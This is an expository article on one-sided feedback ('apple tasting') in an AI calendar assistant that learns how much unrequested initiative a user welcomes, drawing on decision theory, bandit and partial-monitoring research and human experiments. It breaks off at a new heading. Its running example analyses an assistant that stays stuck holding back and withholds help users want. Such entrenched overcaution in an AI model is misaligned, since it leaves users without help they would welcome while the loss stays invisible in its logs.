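# One-sided feedback when an AI assistant learns how much initiative a user welcomes

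## What an assistant learns by acting and by holding back

Many AI assistants that manage a person's calendar, mail or files can take steps the user did not ask for, such as sending a reminder or rearranging an appointment. *Initiative* means taking or offering such a step. Users differ in how much initiative they want, and the same user may want more of it in one situation than in another. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) model a proactive assistant's day as a series of opportunities to either start an interaction or stay silent. They note that repeated misjudgements lead people to ignore the assistant's suggestions or disable the feature.

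An assistant can try to learn from experience what a particular user welcomes, but the feedback it gets depends on what it chooses to do. A user can object to a step the assistant took but usually won't comment on one it never took. Feedback that follows only one of two choices is *one-sided feedback*, which computer scientists have studied since 1992 under the name *apple tasting*.

### The clashing meetings

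Suppose an assistant sees that two of its user's meetings clash on Thursday afternoon. It could move one to a free slot on Friday without being asked. Or it could *hold back*, which means taking no unrequested step when one is possible.

If the assistant moves the meeting and the user did not want that, the error is *overreach*. Perhaps the user meant to leave the first meeting early, and now has to apologise to a colleague and restore the old time. The loss from overreach, written c_o, is 4 units in this example. If the assistant holds back although the user would have welcomed the move, the error is *underreach*, and the user has to notice the clash and sort it out alone. The loss from underreach, c_u, is 1 unit. The loss is zero in the other two cases, where the assistant chose correctly.

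| | The user would welcome the move | The user would not welcome the move |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant moves the meeting** | Loss: 0. The assistant observes: welcome. | Loss: 4 (overreach). The assistant observes: unwelcome. |
| **The assistant holds back** | Loss: 1 (underreach). The assistant observes: nothing. | Loss: 0. The assistant observes: nothing. |

The assistant does not know which column it is in. What it may have is an estimate of the *welcome rate*, p, the probability that this user would welcome initiative in this kind of situation. Moving the meeting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_o. Holding back goes wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × c_u. Acting is the better choice when

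(1 − p) × c_o < p × c_u

and rearranging this gives

p > c_o / (c_o + c_u).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. With a loss of 4 for an unwelcome move and 1 for holding back a welcome one, it is 4/5, or 0.8. At a welcome rate of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.4 for moving the meeting and 0.9 for holding back, so the assistant should move it. At 0.7, the expected losses are 1.2 and 0.7, so it should hold back, even though this user would welcome the move seven times out of ten. Elkan (2001) gives a similar example from banking in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because the two possible mistakes have such different costs.

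Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same reasoning to a real calendar assistant, a prototype called LookOut, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read the email message that the user had just opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and used that estimate to decide whether to open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigns a utility to each of the four outcomes and finds the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. In his version a correct choice need not score zero, because the threshold depends only on the difference in utility between the two choices in each column of the table. Suppose, for instance, that every move came with a notice, and reading it lowered the user's utility by 0.2 units. An unwelcome move would then be 4.2 units worse than holding back and a welcome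 one only 0.8 units better, so the threshold would rise to 4.2/5, or 0.84.

The costs also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that a missing service does more harm when the user is in a rush, which lowers it. In the running example, a user about to board a plane might lose 4 units from an unresolved clash instead of 1, which would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Elkan shows that multiplying every entry in a cost table by the same positive number doesn't change the best decisions, so costs of 40 and 10 would still give a threshold of 0.8.

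### Full, bandit and one-sided feedback

An assistant can use the threshold only if it has a reasonable estimate of p, and how it can get that estimate depends on the feedback.

Under *full feedback*, the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. This is the standard setting of online classification, in which a learner labels items one at a time and improves as it goes. The calendar assistant would have full feedback if the user went through the week's clashes every Friday and marked each one "I would have liked you to move this" or "I would not". An assistant that never moved a meeting would learn the welcome rate just as fast as one that moved every meeting.

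Under *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the loss from the action it chose. If a user rated how each clash turned out on the table's scale, whatever the assistant did, the assistant would see a 1 or a 0 after holding back. A 1 would mean that the user would have welcomed the move. Because there are only two actions and two possible answers, and the assistant knows the losses in the table, it would learn as much from bandit feedback as from full feedback.

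With one-sided feedback, the assistant does not always see that number, because it finds out what the user thought only if it moves the meeting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) write the problem as two separate matrices, one for losses and one for observations. For the running example, with the "welcome" column first, the row for holding back is (1, 0) in the loss matrix and (nothing, nothing) in the observation matrix. The loss from holding back therefore depends on whether the user would have welcomed the move, but the assistant observes nothing in either case. Such problems belong to *partial monitoring*, the general theory of repeated decisions in which what the learner sees may differ from the loss it incurs. Grant and Leslie count apple tasting among its simplest cases.

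Underreach therefore harms the user without giving the assistant any signal. The user spends ten minutes rearranging Thursday, or sits in the wrong meeting, and the assistant's record of that day is the same as if holding back had been right. So an assistant that starts with too low an estimate of p can keep holding back and never collect the evidence against its estimate. The problem is worse when overreach would do a lot of harm, because the threshold is then higher and the assistant holds back, observing nothing, in more situations.

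A loss can be real but invisible when it is a gain that someone failed to make. Elkan discusses a cost table that researchers had published with a dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan calls the table incoherent as an account of the bank's money. A bank that refuses an applicant has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The 1 is a profit the bank failed to make, measured from a different starting point than the 5.

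The table for the clashing meetings has the same shape, and each number in it is how much worse off the user ends up than under the other choice in the same situation. On that reading the threshold is correct, because it depends only on comparisons within a column. One could equally measure every outcome against what happens when the assistant does nothing. Holding back would then score 0 in both columns, a welcome move would gain 1, an unwelcome move would lose 4, and the threshold would still be 0.8. Under this scoring, though, even a learner that sees its own score learns nothing from holding back, since the score is 0 either way. Grant and Leslie note more generally that rescaling the losses turns apple tasting into a bandit problem with two options, one of which always scores zero. An assistant's activity log resembles this second scoring, because it can show complaints about meetings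 the assistant moved but has no entry for help the assistant did not give.

### Where apple tasting comes from

The name comes from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, a conference paper in theoretical computer science. In the standard model of the time, a learner saw an item, accepted or rejected it, and then found out the appropriate response. Helmbold and colleagues changed only the feedback, which their learner gets only when it accepts. They analysed this problem by relating it to a version of the standard model that counts false acceptances and false rejections separately, much as c_o and c_u separate overreach from underreach. The longer journal version, *Apple tasting* (2000), calls the two classes of item good and bad instances.

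Later papers tell the apple story in two ways, which can confuse readers. In Grant and Leslie's version, a worker in a packing plant decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it. The plant cannot sell a tasted apple, but an untasted bad apple goes to market, so the worker wants to taste the bad ones. In *Apple Tasting*, by Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), the learner instead loses by tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one. In both versions, the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to taste it. The second version fits the assistant better, because tasting is right when the apple is good, just as acting is right when the user welcomes it.

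Each part of that version matches something in the calendar example. The apple is the moment when the assistant notices the clash. Its skin is what the assistant can consider beforehand, such as who called the two meetings and how the user has treated similar ones. Tasting is moving the meeting, and discarding is holding back. Overreach is tasting a rotten apple, and underreach is discarding a good one. In the formal version, the learner predicts "1" or "0" for each item and sees the true label only after predicting "1", which corresponds to the assistant acting.

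The formal version that Raman and colleagues study also includes an adversary, who may choose the items and their labels to make the learner fail. The adversary is there to prove guarantees that hold for any sequence of events, not to describe how users behave. Grant and Leslie instead assume that the probability of an item belonging to class 1 depends on its visible features through a fixed rule that the learner does not know. The welcome rate p is such a probability for one kind of situation.

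One-sided feedback also occurs in other fields. Raman and colleagues describe spam filtering, where people often do not check the messages classed as spam, so the filter gets feedback only on the mail it lets through. A genuine message in the spam folder is like a meeting that the assistant should have moved but didn't. Grant and Leslie add credit card fraud, where a company can find out at once whether a payment was fraudulent only by investigating it. Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, name lending and hiring, where the decision-maker gets feedback only on the people it accepts. In the loan table that Elkan criticises, the ratio of costs is nearly the same as the assistant's. With a cost of 5 for a default and 1 for refusing a good customer, a bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A cautious bank therefore doesn't learn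 which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, just as a cautious assistant doesn't learn which of the meetings it left alone should have been moved. For lenders, this is also a problem of measurement.

### What the model leaves out

The table makes three simplifying assumptions, and real users depart from all of them.

The table assumes that acting always reveals the user's reaction, but many unrequested steps get no answer. Horvitz, for example, designed LookOut to wait for a while, make an apologetic gesture and disappear if a user was too busy to reply to its offer. Such silence fits either column of the table.

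The assumption that holding back never reveals anything can be wrong, because a user who wanted the help may go and get it. If a LookOut user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the system stored that message as an example that called for scheduling, whether or not it had offered to help.

It also assumes that a user's tolerance for initiative is stable. In Grant and Leslie's model, the rule linking features to classes stays the same, whereas Xuan and colleagues point to long-term studies in which people's expectations of their assistants developed with use. A user may welcome initiative in June that would have been overreach in January. If the assistant held back in the months between, its records would not show the change under one-sided feedback.

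## How a cautious assistant stays cautious

When two meetings clash, an assistant holds back if its estimate of the welcome rate is below the action threshold. Holding back gives it no new evidence, so its estimate stays the same and it holds back at the next clash too. This is correct if the estimate is accurate, but if the estimate is too low, the assistant makes the same mistake at every clash.

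An estimate that is too high doesn't last in this way. The assistant moves meetings that the user wanted left alone, the user objects, and the estimate falls until it is below the threshold.

### Two starting beliefs about the same user

If a user would welcome 95% of the moves, an assistant that knew this would move a meeting at every clash. Each move has an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units, while holding back has an expected loss of 0.95 units, which is 0.75 units worse.

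The assistant does not know the rate p. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it after each observation. For an unknown probability, statisticians often use the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Each welcome move adds 1 to a, and each unwelcome move adds 1 to b. To minimise its expected loss at the current clash, the assistant only has to compare the mean with 0.8.

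Suppose the prior is Beta(3, 1), which has a mean of 0.75. On that estimate, the expected loss is 1 unit for moving the meeting and 0.75 units for holding back, so the assistant holds back. Because it then observes nothing, the prior stays at Beta(3, 1) and the assistant never acts. Compared with an assistant that always moves the meeting, it loses 0.75 units per clash on average, or 750 units over 1,000 clashes, and none of this loss appears in its log.

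This prior is moderate, with a 49% probability that the user's welcome rate is above 0.8. Two welcome moves in a row would have raised the mean to 5/6, or about 0.83, and the assistant would have kept acting. There was a 90% chance that this user would have welcomed both moves.

Suppose the assistant starts with Beta(5, 1) instead. The mean is 5/6, so the assistant moves the first meeting and learns from the reaction. Its later behavior depends on when the first refusal comes.

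| First refusal comes on | Estimate before the move | Estimate after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Move 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Move 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Move 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

A refusal on any of the first three moves brings the estimate below 0.8, and the assistant stops for good. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A refusal on the fourth move leaves the estimate at exactly 0.8, where both choices have the same expected loss. If the assistant keeps acting at that point, it can still stop later, for instance after two refusals in its first eight moves, and the total probability that it eventually stops is about 17%. So about one in six users of this kind would permanently lose the help because of a little bad luck near the start.

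The same assistant can do only limited harm to a user who dislikes its moves. Its stopping rule is equivalent to keeping a running score, in which a welcome move adds 1 point and an unwelcome one subtracts 4, and stopping when the total falls below −1. From −1, one refusal brings the total to −5, its lowest possible value. The points also measure the user's gain or loss compared with an assistant that never acts. This user can therefore lose at most 5 units because the starting estimate was too high, whereas the Beta(3, 1) assistant's user loses 750 units over 1,000 clashes and keeps losing after that. An overreaching assistant with a more confident prior would need more refusals before it stopped, but the user would keep refusing.

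### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations call this pattern the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark, retold by Fujikawa (2009) in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, even when it is cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that people and organisations who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. These include new options and risky ones, whose results vary more and so are more likely to look bad at first. A learner who avoids such options may have stopped collecting evidence about them, though an observer might conclude that the learner dislikes risk or change.

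Denrell and March also find that the bias is weaker when a learner adapts slowly or imprecisely, or has an unreliable memory. A calendar assistant that gradually discounted old reactions might try again in June after a refusal in January. But such a learner also takes longer to give up options that really are bad.

The calendar assistant in the two examples stops completely. Many learners only cut back, as an employer might hire fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience without ruling it out. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains in this milder case. In the paper's example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The learner then averages all the payoffs. The expected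 final average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average.

To see why, compare a learner whose first two payoffs average +1 with one whose first two average −1. Both are off by the same amount. The lucky learner starts with a total of 2 and makes ten more observations, so its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. The unlucky learner starts with a total of −2 and makes only one more, so its expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. On average, the further observations remove most of the lucky learner's error but only a third of the unlucky learner's. Denrell proves that, for any distribution of payoffs, the expected final average is too low if the learner always makes at least one more observation and makes more of them the better the first average was.

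In Denrell's model the bias disappears in the long run, because the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean. An assistant would eventually correct its estimate if it still moved a meeting now and then, though this might take a long time, but not if it had stopped altogether.

A Bayesian learner puts less trust in three observations than in twelve, but Denrell finds that most Bayesian learners still end up with beliefs that are too low. In a simulation with the same sampling rule and a normal prior centred on 0, 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief when the variance of the payoffs was 1, and 57.7% when it was 5, although only half of the true means were negative. The beliefs are still correct on average, meaning that their mean equals the mean of the prior. This is because learners with negative beliefs have small samples, which keep their beliefs close to 0, while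 learners with positive beliefs have larger samples and can move further from it.

Denrell's proof that most learners underestimate covers normal distributions, but the calendar example behaves similarly. Suppose a company gives the Beta(5, 1) assistant to a large number of users whose welcome rates follow a Beta(5, 1) distribution, so that the prior is exactly right for this population. About 33% of the users have a welcome rate below 0.8, and for them the assistant should stop. But about 56% of the assistants eventually stop, so almost a quarter of all users end up with an assistant that has stopped when they would be better off with one that acts. The average estimate across all the assistants stays at 5/6, the true average welcome rate, so a company that checked only whether its assistants were right on average would not detect the problem.

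### Learners that look ahead

All these calendar assistants are *myopic*, meaning that they choose the option with the lower expected loss at the present clash and give no weight to what they might learn for later ones. Work on *bandit problems* shows that foresight helps but does not always prevent the loop. In these problems, a learner with bandit feedback repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The options are called "arms", after the levers of slot machines. With Grant and Leslie's rescaling, holding back is an arm whose reward is always 0.

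Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, explain that a myopic bandit learner, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, in most settings has some chance of getting stuck on an inferior arm, because playing one arm gives no information about the others. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives a simple example with two arms, one with a fixed reward and one with an unknown average reward. Once the learner abandons the unknown arm, its belief about that arm never changes.

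An option whose payoff varies can also be uninformative. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct but not which. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so making or missing a sale there doesn't help the seller tell which curve is correct. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always sets the most profitable price for the next customer can settle on such a price and stop learning too early. Similarly, when the calendar assistant holds back, it doesn't learn whether the user would have welcomed more initiative.

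A far-sighted learner would accept a small loss now for information that will be useful later. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied such a learner: a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices to maximise profit over an endless future, with later profits counting for less than earlier ones. Keskin and Zeevi report that, in Rothschild's model, even the optimal policy has a positive probability of never identifying the best price. Rothschild called this *incomplete learning*. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, analysed a more general problem. They found that, under general conditions, the learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal only in some cases.

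The Beta(3, 1) assistant illustrates how stopping on the worse option can be rational. Suppose it now looks ahead and gives each clash 90% of the weight of the one before. Its estimate is still 0.75, so moving the first meeting has an expected loss of 0.25 units compared with holding back. But the user may welcome most moves, in which case the assistant would gain at many later clashes. Moving meetings until the first refusal and then stopping has an expected discounted gain of about 0.8 units. The far-sighted assistant therefore moves the first meeting, even though its current beliefs favour holding back. This is a *probe*, meaning initiative taken partly to learn the user's reaction.

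Suppose the user refuses. The belief becomes Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, and moving another meeting would now have an expected loss of 1 unit. Even if one more move revealed the user's exact welcome rate, that knowledge would be worth only about 0.065 units per later clash, because under this belief the probability that the rate is above 0.8 is just 18%. With a weight of 90%, all the later clashes together count as much as nine present ones, so the information is worth at most about 0.6 units. This is less than the expected loss of 1 unit, so the assistant is right to stop, given what it knows.

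If the user is the one who would have welcomed 95% of the moves, the assistant has settled on the worse option and will never find out. This user has a 5% chance of refusing the first move. An assistant that gave more weight to the future would continue through more refusals. But for any fixed discount, a long enough run of early refusals will still stop it, and even a very willing user might produce one.

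This result depends on the discount. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, discusses the Gittins index rule, which scores each arm by its expected payoff and the value of learning more about it. The survey calls the belief that this rule leads to incomplete learning a myth, because it is true only with discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the rule leads to complete learning without discounting. For an assistant, a discount might represent the chance that the user changes jobs or switches to another product, which would leave the assistant less time to use what it learned. Some learning rules avoid incomplete learning by never giving up testing entirely.

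A calendar assistant that holds back every time receives no observations, so even a rapid change in the user's wishes would not change its estimate. Keskin and Zeevi study a related model in which the learner keeps receiving observations, and they find that even there, changes in the quantity being estimated often fail to free a stuck learner. Small variations in the learner's choices help against incomplete learning, but similar fluctuations in the quantity do not rule it out. A change helps if the quantity drifts away from the uninformative point fast enough.

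### Experiments with people

People get one-sided feedback when they decide whether to trust someone. They discover their mistake if they trust a dishonest person, but usually not if they refuse to trust an honest one. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this helps explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money.

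The psychologist Jeremy Dean describes the game in *The Trust Gap*. Each of the 120 participants saw 56 videos. They could keep €7.50 or hand it to the person in the video. If they handed it over, the pot could grow to €30, and the other person could choose whether to return half. Trusting paid off on average if the chance of getting €15 back was above 50%. Participants thought 52% of the people in the videos would share the money, but 80% would.

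Fetchenhauer and Dunning compared participants who received no feedback, participants who learned the other person's decision only when they had trusted that person, and participants who always learned it. The last group became less cynical than either of the others. According to Dean, their estimate rose to 71%, and they handed over the money 70.1% of the time.

The comparison is good evidence that missing feedback lets low estimates persist. It is weaker evidence that one-sided feedback created them, since people who got no feedback at all were cynical too. Like the Beta(3, 1) assistant, the participants seem to have started with a low estimate and had too few observations to change it. Even feedback in every case left some error, as 71% is still below 80%.

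Fetchenhauer and colleagues also discuss another explanation, which Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* summarises as "better safe than sorry". People may systematically underestimate others because misplaced trust is harmful. The two explanations are compatible. People could start with low estimates because they fear a harmful mistake, then keep them because feedback is missing. But an assistant's action threshold already accounts for the harm from overreach, so an assistant that also lowered its estimate of p for that reason would count the same harm twice.

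In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game, every video showed a different stranger, whereas an assistant deals with the same user repeatedly. A meta-analysis, *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, covers experiments in which people play several rounds and can learn how a partner behaves. Participants learned less when the experimenters had first given them a negative impression of the partner's trustworthiness or morality. The loop would produce this result, but so would a prior belief too strong for the evidence to change much.

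Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, ran a cleaner test of one-sided feedback, with gains and losses close to those in the calendar example. They recruited 101 people online to play beekeepers. On each of 64 trials, a participant saw a cartoon bee and chose whether to harvest honey from its hive. Harvesting added $0.02 to the participant's bonus if the bee was friendly and took away $0.10 if it was dangerous, so it was worthwhile only when the probability of a friendly bee was above 5/6. The 16 varieties of bee differed in four features, such as whether the body was striped or spotted. A quarter of the varieties, those with a particular combination of two features, were dangerous.

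One group found out whether a bee was dangerous only if they tried to harvest, while the other group found out every time. In a surprise test afterwards, without feedback, participants who had always received feedback chose correctly in 81.5% of trials, against 71.5% for those with one-sided feedback. The one-sided group also thought that more of the hives were dangerous (35.8% against 28.2%, when the true figure was 25%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

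Rich and Gureckis trace the errors to overgeneralisation. If only striped bees with double wings are dangerous, someone who has been stung by one may start to avoid all striped bees. They then never try the harmless striped varieties, so they never discover the mistake. Participants with one-sided feedback followed such single-feature rules more closely than the other participants did. An assistant could make the same error. If a user objected when it moved a client meeting to a Friday, it might stop moving client meetings altogether, even though the user only wanted to keep Fridays free.

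The bee experiment also gives reasons for caution. The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned in the test, partly because a few participants with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive and were often stung. The two Beta examples also show the simpler version of the hot stove effect, with a single uncertain option, which Rich and Gureckis note has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

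Fujikawa's study of risky choice from experience shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect. He asked 42 students in Kyoto to choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three problems. In one problem, the first button gave 4 points with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2, while the second always gave 3. The students saw only the payoff from the button they pressed. They chose the better, riskier button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

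Fujikawa takes the lower figure as a sign that the hot stove effect is stronger than earlier work had suggested. The results for individual students fit that reading, since eight of the 42 pressed the better button in fewer than 5% of the rounds, and three of those eight pressed it only once. But some students may have preferred a guaranteed payoff, and Fujikawa had no comparison group that also saw what the other button would have paid. The two percentages also come from separate experiments with different participants, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than the bee experiment.

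### From people to software

A learner, human or not, can fall into this loop if its choices follow its estimate and its estimate changes only after it acts. Rich and Gureckis simulated their version of it with a standard model of how people learn categories. The model kept avoiding some good prospects when it received feedback only on those it approached. It did not develop this bias when it received feedback on the same share of trials, picked at random. The bias therefore came from which cases the model learned about, not how many. An assistant might likewise collect hundreds of reactions to moves it was already confident about and still learn nothing about the clashes where it always holds back.

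The size of the effect in people is a poor guide to its size in software. The beekeepers who had to harvest to learn anything harvested more than the other group in the first 16 trials, which suggests that they valued the information. An assistant that compares its estimate with a threshold won't act to gain information unless its designers build that in. This may be one reason the simple hot stove effect is hard to produce in people but follows from the arithmetic for the Beta(5, 1) assistant.

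*Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, points out that friends and bosses also lead people into activities they would otherwise have avoided, which can correct a bad impression. The closest equivalent for a calendar assistant is a user asking it to move a meeting. The assistant then learns that the user wanted this meeting moved, but not whether the user would have welcomed the same move if the assistant had made it unasked. Software can also have a better memory than people, which is a disadvantage here. An assistant that keeps exact counts gives a refusal from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so it lacks the accidental second chances that Denrell and March describe.

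An assistant has one advantage over a person deciding whom to trust, because its developers may be able to combine records from many users. Copies of the assistant that act can then supply evidence for those that hold back. This fails if every copy starts with the Beta(3, 1) prior and follows the same myopic rule, because no copy ever moves a meeting and the combined records contain no reactions.

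Some assistants may not learn from individual users, and instead have a fixed level of initiative that their developers adjust between versions. The feedback loop can then run through the developers. If they rely on complaints, they will see overreach and reduce it, but they will not see the meetings that users would have liked the assistant to move.

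## How hard the problem is, and what asking changes

An assistant that starts with too low an estimate of the welcome rate can hold back permanently. Partial monitoring theory can show whether a better way of choosing would avoid this or whether one-sided feedback makes it unavoidable, because the theory's results cover every possible learning rule.

The measure of performance in this theory is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. In the calendar example, the fixed rules are "always move the meeting" and "always hold back". Suppose a user would have welcomed 95 moves out of 100. Always moving would have lost 4 units on each of the 5 unwelcome moves, for a total of 20. Always holding back would have lost 1 unit on each of the 95 welcome moves it missed, for a total of 95. An assistant that held back every time therefore has a regret of 95 − 20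 = 75.

The main question in the theory is how fast regret grows with the number of clashes, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per clash shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the assistant keeps losing the same amount per clash. *Minimax regret* is the lowest regret any learning rule can achieve with the users who are hardest for that rule.

### The game as two matrices

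A *finite partial monitoring game* has a finite list of actions for the learner and a finite list of outcomes. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, define it by a loss matrix L and a feedback matrix H, each with one row per action and one column per outcome. The learner knows both matrices in advance. In each round it suffers the loss in one cell of L but sees only the matching cell of H. For the clashing meetings, the two matrices side by side are:

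| | L: welcome | L: unwelcome | H: welcome | H: unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move the meeting** | 0 | 4 | "welcome" | "unwelcome" |
| **Hold back** | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

The symbols in H are arbitrary. As Zhang and Tewari (2023) explain in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, only which symbols in a row differ matters. If a user objects to every unwelcome move and says nothing about welcome ones, the assistant still learns everything it needs, because silence after a move means approval.

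*Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2024) expresses the same asymmetry with *signal matrices*, which turn the probabilities of the outcomes into the probabilities of what the learner sees. The signal matrix for moving has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the assistant sees "welcome" with probability p and "unwelcome" with probability 1 − p. The matrix for holding back has the single row (1, 1), which gives p + (1 − p) = 1, so the assistant is certain to see no feedback, whatever p is.

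### Neighbours and observability

A learner has to find out which of its actions is better without incurring too much loss along the way. Some pairs of actions need no direct comparison. Each action has a *cell*, the set of outcome probabilities at which no other action has a lower expected loss. The cell for holding back runs from a welcome rate of 0 to 0.8, and the cell for moving runs from 0.8 to 1. Two actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a border. With two outcomes, the border is a single point, which here is the action threshold.

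The learner only needs to know the differences between the actions' losses, not the losses themselves. A game is *globally observable* if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbouring actions using feedback from all its actions, including those never worth taking for their own sake. It is *locally observable* if the learner can estimate each of these differences using only feedback from the two neighbours and any other actions that are equally good on the border between them.

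In symbols, take two neighbouring actions i and j. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, look for a function v that assigns a number to each action k and each symbol the learner might see after it, such that for every outcome x

Σₖ v(k, H(k, x)) = L(i, x) − L(j, x).

The game is globally observable if such a function exists for every pair of neighbours. For local observability, v must also be zero for every action except i, j and any that are equally good on the border between them.

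In the calendar example, the loss from moving minus the loss from holding back is −1 if the user would welcome the move and 4 if not. Let v be −1 after "welcome", 4 after "unwelcome" and 0 after holding back. The equation then holds in both columns and uses only the two neighbouring actions. The game is locally observable because acting reveals the difference in loss between acting and not acting.

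The assistant can also use v to estimate this difference. Suppose it moves 10% of the clashing meetings, chosen at random. It divides v by 0.1, so it records −10 after a welcome move, 40 after an unwelcome one and 0 after holding back. For the user who welcomes 95% of moves, the average entry is 0.1 × (0.95 × −10 + 0.05 × 40) = −0.75, which is the correct difference per clash. The method works for any probability of moving above zero, but fails if the assistant never moves, because it would have to divide by zero.

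### Four possible rates

The *classification theorem* covers all finite partial monitoring games. In each of them, minimax regret follows one of four patterns:

- It is zero if no two actions are neighbours, because one action is then always best.
- It is of order √T if there are neighbours and the game is locally observable.
- It is of order T^(2/3) if the game is globally but not locally observable.
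- It grows in proportion to T in all other games.

Researchers call these games trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. Proving the theorem took almost two decades. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer found a rule in 2001 whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) in every game that is not hopeless. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered this bound to T^(2/3) in 2006 and showed that no rule can do better in some games. Bartók and colleagues had classified nearly all games by 2014, and Lattimore and Szepesvári classified the rest. The four rates apply only to games with finitely many outcomes. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) note in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* that with infinitely many outcomes, regret can grow as T raised to essentially any power between 1/2 and 1.

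If the number of clashes grows a hundredfold, worst-case regret grows tenfold in an easy game, about 22-fold in a hard one and a hundredfold in a hopeless one.

The calendar game is easy. Grant and Leslie report that regret in apple tasting can be held to a rate of √T, whether the outcomes are random or chosen by an adversary. Some learning rules therefore do almost as well over many clashes as the better fixed rule, even with only the feedback the Beta(3, 1) assistant gets. That assistant instead loses 0.75 units per clash with a user who welcomes 95% of moves, so its regret grows linearly. One-sided feedback traps an assistant only if it also follows a rule that acts only when its current estimate is above the threshold.

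The rate is √T because each experiment adds little expected loss when the assistant needs many of them. If the user's welcome rate is 0.6, each experimental move adds 1 unit of expected loss compared with holding back, but after about six moves the typical error in the observed rate is no larger than 0.2, the distance from 0.6 to 0.8. If the welcome rate is 0.78, the distance is only 0.02 and the assistant needs about 400 moves, but each adds only 0.1 units. The six moves add 6 units in total and the 400 moves add 40. Bartók and colleagues give the general argument. If two actions differ by δ in expected loss, the number of trials needed is proportional to 1/δ², so the total loss they add is proportional to 1/δ. The learner also can't lose more than δT by choosing the worse action throughout. Whatever δ is, the smaller of 1/δ and δT is at most √T.

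### The same game as a one-armed bandit

Grant and Leslie's rescaling measures every outcome against holding back, which turns the calendar game into a bandit problem with one uncertain arm. Holding back scores 0. Moving the meeting scores c_u = 1 if the user welcomes it, which has probability p, and −c_o = −4 if not, so its average score is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4.

This change of scale subtracts the same number from both losses in a column, so the difference between any two rules and the regret stay the same. The information is also the same, since a payoff of 1 means "welcome" and a payoff of −4 means "unwelcome". Results about bandits therefore apply to the assistant. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* that minimax regret in a bandit problem with k arms is at most √(2kT) when losses lie between 0 and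 1. With two arms and payoffs that span 5 units, the limit for the calendar is 5 × √(4T) = 10√T units.

When the assistant moves a meeting, it learns the loss from both of its options. In this respect, apple tasting is more like full feedback than like an ordinary bandit problem, where playing one arm reveals nothing about the others. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) therefore groups apple tasting with full information in a class of "strongly revealing" problems.

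### Users who never object

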